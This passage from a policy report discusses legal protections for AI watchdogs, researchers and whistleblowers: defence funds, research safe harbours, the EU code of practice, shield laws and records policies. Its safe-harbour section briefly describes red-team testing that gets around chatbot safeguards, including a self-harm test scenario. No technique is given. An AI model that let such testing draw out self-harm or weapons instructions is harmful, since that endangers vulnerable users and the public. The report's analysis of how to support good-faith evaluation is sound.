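Free legal help suits a group with no money, but nobody has to provide it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press advises newsrooms and freelancers without charge. *Subpoena threats and their impact on local journalists* (Reporters Committee, 2022) notes that private litigants as well as prosecutors demand journalists' records, often from small newsrooms or freelancers who can't afford to resist. The Press Freedom Defense Fund, which The Intercept (2025) relaunched, offers money to newsrooms and reporters facing serious legal threats and helps them find their weak points in advance.

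Protect the Protest, a coalition of advocacy groups, is a better fit for watchdogs that campaign. Its *Get Support* offers activists, journalists and small media organisations help finding a lawyer, raising money for a defence and handling publicity. One member, the Water Protector Legal Collective, also helps people fight what it calls "SLAPP subpoenas". But the coalition promises legal defence only "where resources allow". Emailing it also doesn't create a confidential lawyer-client relationship, so it is safer for a watchdog to leave sources' names out of its first message.

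Volunteer lawyers can also have conflicts of interest. Many large law firms work for technology companies, or hope to, and may be unable or unwilling to represent a critic of one.

Insiders have more specialised help. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists three organisations that offer free legal advice and grants. According to the guide, legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. One of the three organisations is LASST, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The other two, Psst.org and The Signals Network, can help with living expenses, security and media training, which LASST doesn't cover.

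LASST's fund may be the most useful to watchdogs. According to AIWI's *LASST*, the fund can pay subpoena costs "regardless of source or form", and it helps whistleblowers' supporters, including journalists, if they need the money. A nonprofit would have a good argument that it qualified if it received a subpoena for its conversations with an insider, but not if it worked only from public documents.

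The fund may no longer be open. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, last changed in April 2026, marks it "Inactive", but AIWI still lists it.

An insider also has good reason to talk to a lawyer before talking to a watchdog. Attorney-client privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice, but a watchdog may have to fight in court to keep the same conversation private. AIWI advises insiders to make contact through a new email account and never from a work device.

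### Safe harbours for independent research

A developer that objects to researchers testing its chatbot could sue them for breaking its terms of service, but it is more likely to close their accounts, because doing so costs almost nothing and doesn't require a court's approval.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that exposes flaws in models, such as getting around their safeguards. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem". The paper's evidence that researchers were holding back came from informal conversations with colleagues, so it can't show how common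 this was. The paper acknowledged that this evidence also left out people who had never dared to start such research.

They proposed that developers offer two safe harbours, or promises of protection for anyone who follows certain rules. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research, and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. It would also treat their testing as authorised under the federal anti-hacking law that X used against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

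For example, a researcher might pose as a suicidal teenager in 3,000 automated conversations to test whether a chatbot gives such users instructions for hurting themselves. If the company's software flags and closes the account, a researcher without a safe harbour may lose access to a tool they need for all their other work. A safe harbour lets them show an independent reviewer that they followed the rules, get the account back and publish the results.

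The protection a safe harbour offers depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbours for security research left that decision to the companies' "sole discretion", so either company could have withdrawn protection from research that embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues suggested ending this discretion by having universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or by having independent reviewers hear appeals.

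The main objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues replied that only people who had followed the law and the disclosure rules could claim protection, and that a reviewer could check this afterwards. Checking afterwards works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because the model may have explained how to make a weapon before anyone reviews the case. Approval in advance would reduce that danger but could shut out critics who don't work at a university.

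Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft, though it left the limits unclear. In January 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) still found that the terms of many prominent AI tools discouraged this work, and that some researchers had been told to redact their findings. A year later HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue over good-faith testing and to waive some of their terms of service, but the announcement doesn't mention account bans.

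Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the new standard. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI selected and commissioned many of its own outside testers. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but wanted to coordinate the timing.

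The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the clearest promise of protection. Companies that sign it agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for what they publish, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, much less than the 90 days common in security research.

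But the promise covers evaluators the company has given access to, under selection criteria it writes itself, so an uninvited critic with an ordinary account may not qualify. The code is also voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI signed it in 2025, shortly before subpoenaing the nonprofits. Signing didn't conflict with the subpoenas, because the code doesn't cover subpoenas to groups that haven't tested a model.

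### What companies could promise

Frontier developers have made at least one commitment that directly helps critics. OpenAI released most former employees from nondisparagement clauses in 2024, and Anthropic stopped using them routinely. AIWI attributes these changes to Daniel Kokotajlo's disclosures, the Right to Warn letter and a complaint to the securities regulator. But OpenAI began changing its terms before the letter or the complaint appeared, so earlier press coverage probably mattered more. Either company could go further by releasing everyone who signed such a clause, whatever they want to criticise.

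No frontier developer is known to have made a similar promise about subpoenas, even though a few simple rules would have prevented most of the trouble in 2025.

The first protection would be for a developer to ask a narrow question before serving a subpoena. OpenAI could have written to each nonprofit and asked, "Has Elon Musk, or anyone acting for him, given or promised you money since January 2023?" It could have asked a director to sign the answer under penalty of perjury and to preserve relevant records. Johnston could have replied within an hour. If OpenAI had evidence that an answer was false, it could still have sent a subpoena. The best argument against this is the risk that a letter would give a dishonest recipient time to destroy documents, but a group that did so would have great trouble explaining itself to a judge.

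A developer could also promise to pay small nonparties' legal costs. Rule 45 already lets a judge shift some costs, but only after a dispute reaches court. If OpenAI had offered up to $10,000 to each of the seven nonprofits, it would have spent at most $70,000. The limit would stop recipients from running up large bills at the developer's expense. Even full payment wouldn't protect a confidential source, so a broad subpoena would still do harm.

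Finally, a developer could agree not to demand a group's communications about legislation, except messages to or from its opponent in the lawsuit. Under that rule, OpenAI could have asked Encode for any emails with Musk about SB 53, but not for Encode's discussions with legislators or its own staff.

A company can abandon any of these promises when a dispute becomes important enough. That might be harder if the promise were in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. A promise not to retaliate against outside safety testers would fit there more naturally than rules about subpoenas, and California could probably penalise a developer that broke it.

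### AI laws and settlements with attorneys general

The retaliation protections in the main frontier AI laws and bills cover insiders, not outside critics. SB 53 protects certain employees, and the federal whistleblower proposals that Sayidali and colleagues describe would do the same. None of them would stop a developer from subpoenaing a nonprofit or closing a researcher's account.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes SB 53 as banning confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. This overstates the law's scope, because it doesn't protect warnings to the public or to nonprofits.

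Legislators would have good reason not to completely ban companies from suing or subpoenaing their critics, since some critics lie and some have relevant evidence. They could more easily create a research safe harbour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes one that would protect people from both lawsuits and account bans, but only if they can show they followed set conditions.

Attorneys general can sometimes protect critics without a new law. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual power over OpenAI in 2025 because it needed them not to oppose its restructuring. They obtained promises about its governance, but no publicly known term restricts how it treats critics. They could have asked OpenAI to withdraw its subpoenas to groups that had commented on the restructuring, or at least to limit them to questions about Musk. An attorney general could enforce such a term directly.

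This works only when a company needs something from the state and the official is sympathetic. The Texas attorney general investigated Media Matters while X was suing it, so watchdogs can't assume an attorney general will take their side.

### What watchdogs can do themselves

A watchdog's cheapest precaution is to decide, before anyone threatens it, which records to keep. It might delete routine messages after 60 days, keep the notes that support its published claims, and store sources' names separately from what they said. It has to suspend deletions once it receives a subpoena or expects a lawsuit, but a court will accept a deletion policy that began two years earlier much more readily than a sudden mass deletion.

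Keeping fewer records also makes document review cheaper. In the earlier example of a $50,000 review of 10,000 documents, a group that had kept only 4,000 would have saved $30,000.

A watchdog shouldn't promise sources more secrecy than it can provide. According to Justia's *Reporter Shield Laws*, nearly every state has a shield law, which lets journalists refuse to reveal confidential sources, but the federal government does not. California's law protects a journalist only from being held in contempt. That is still fairly useful to a journalist who isn't a party to the lawsuit, because contempt is the main way a court can punish a witness who refuses to answer. A journalist who is being sued gets less protection, since a judge can penalise a party in other ways.

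The people who run a watchdog may also have to show that they count as journalists. The Reporters Committee's *Introduction to the Reporter's Privilege Compendium* describes the case of Vanessa Leggett, a writer who went to jail in Texas rather than give up her sources. The Justice Department did not apply its policy on subpoenaing journalists to her because it didn't consider an unpublished author a journalist. A nonprofit that publishes regularly, corrects its mistakes and separates reporting from campaigning will have a better argument than one that mostly organises petitions, and will find it easier to join Reporters Shield.

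A nonprofit that publishes the names of its large donors gives a company less reason to demand them and can argue that the information is available elsewhere. Publishing may not prevent a subpoena, though. Encode received one even after including funding information in its amicus brief.

Incorporation generally protects founders' savings from the organisation's debts. But it doesn't protect founders from lawsuits over their own statements, or from subpoenas in their own names like those that Johnston, Calvin and Tegmark received.

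A small group could start with a reserve of $5,000, roughly the price of a careful written objection. It should also find a lawyer in advance, because the deadline for objecting is short. Protect the Protest's *Facing a SLAPP Threat?* (2018) advises groups to prepare a publicity campaign along with their legal response. A public list of a group's official accounts and large donors would help journalists spot impostors and check accusations before repeating them.

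### Which remedies cover which pressure

In the table, "full" means a remedy would prevent most of the harm in a typical case, "partial" means it would help some people or pay some of the cost, and "none" means it would do little or nothing.

| Remedy | Subpoenas | Lawsuits | Contracts and dismissals | Public attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-SLAPP laws | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Whistleblower laws | None | None | Partial | None |
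| Reporters Shield | None | Partial | None | None |
| Media liability insurance | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Volunteer lawyers and coalitions | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| AI whistleblower funds | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Research safe harbours | None | Partial | None | None |
| Company limits on its own subpoenas | Full | None | None | None |
| Release from nondisparagement clauses | None | None | Partial | None |
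| Records and source policies | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Publishing large donors | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| Incorporation | None | Partial | None | None |
| Cash reserves | Partial | Partial | None | None |

The only "full" entry assumes that a developer adopts and follows all three subpoena rules, and no developer is known to have done so.

Research safe harbours look weak in the table because it has no column for account bans, the problem they address best. They would also block contract and hacking claims like the ones X brought against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but not a defamation claim over the published findings.

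AI whistleblower funds offer some help against every kind of pressure, but only to insiders and the people who support them. Their help against public attacks is partial and consists of media training from Psst.org and The Signals Network.

A watchdog's records policy can help protect sources who break confidentiality agreements with their employers. If the watchdog never writes down a source's name, the employer can't find it in the watchdog's files, though a lawyer could still question the watchdog's director about it under oath.
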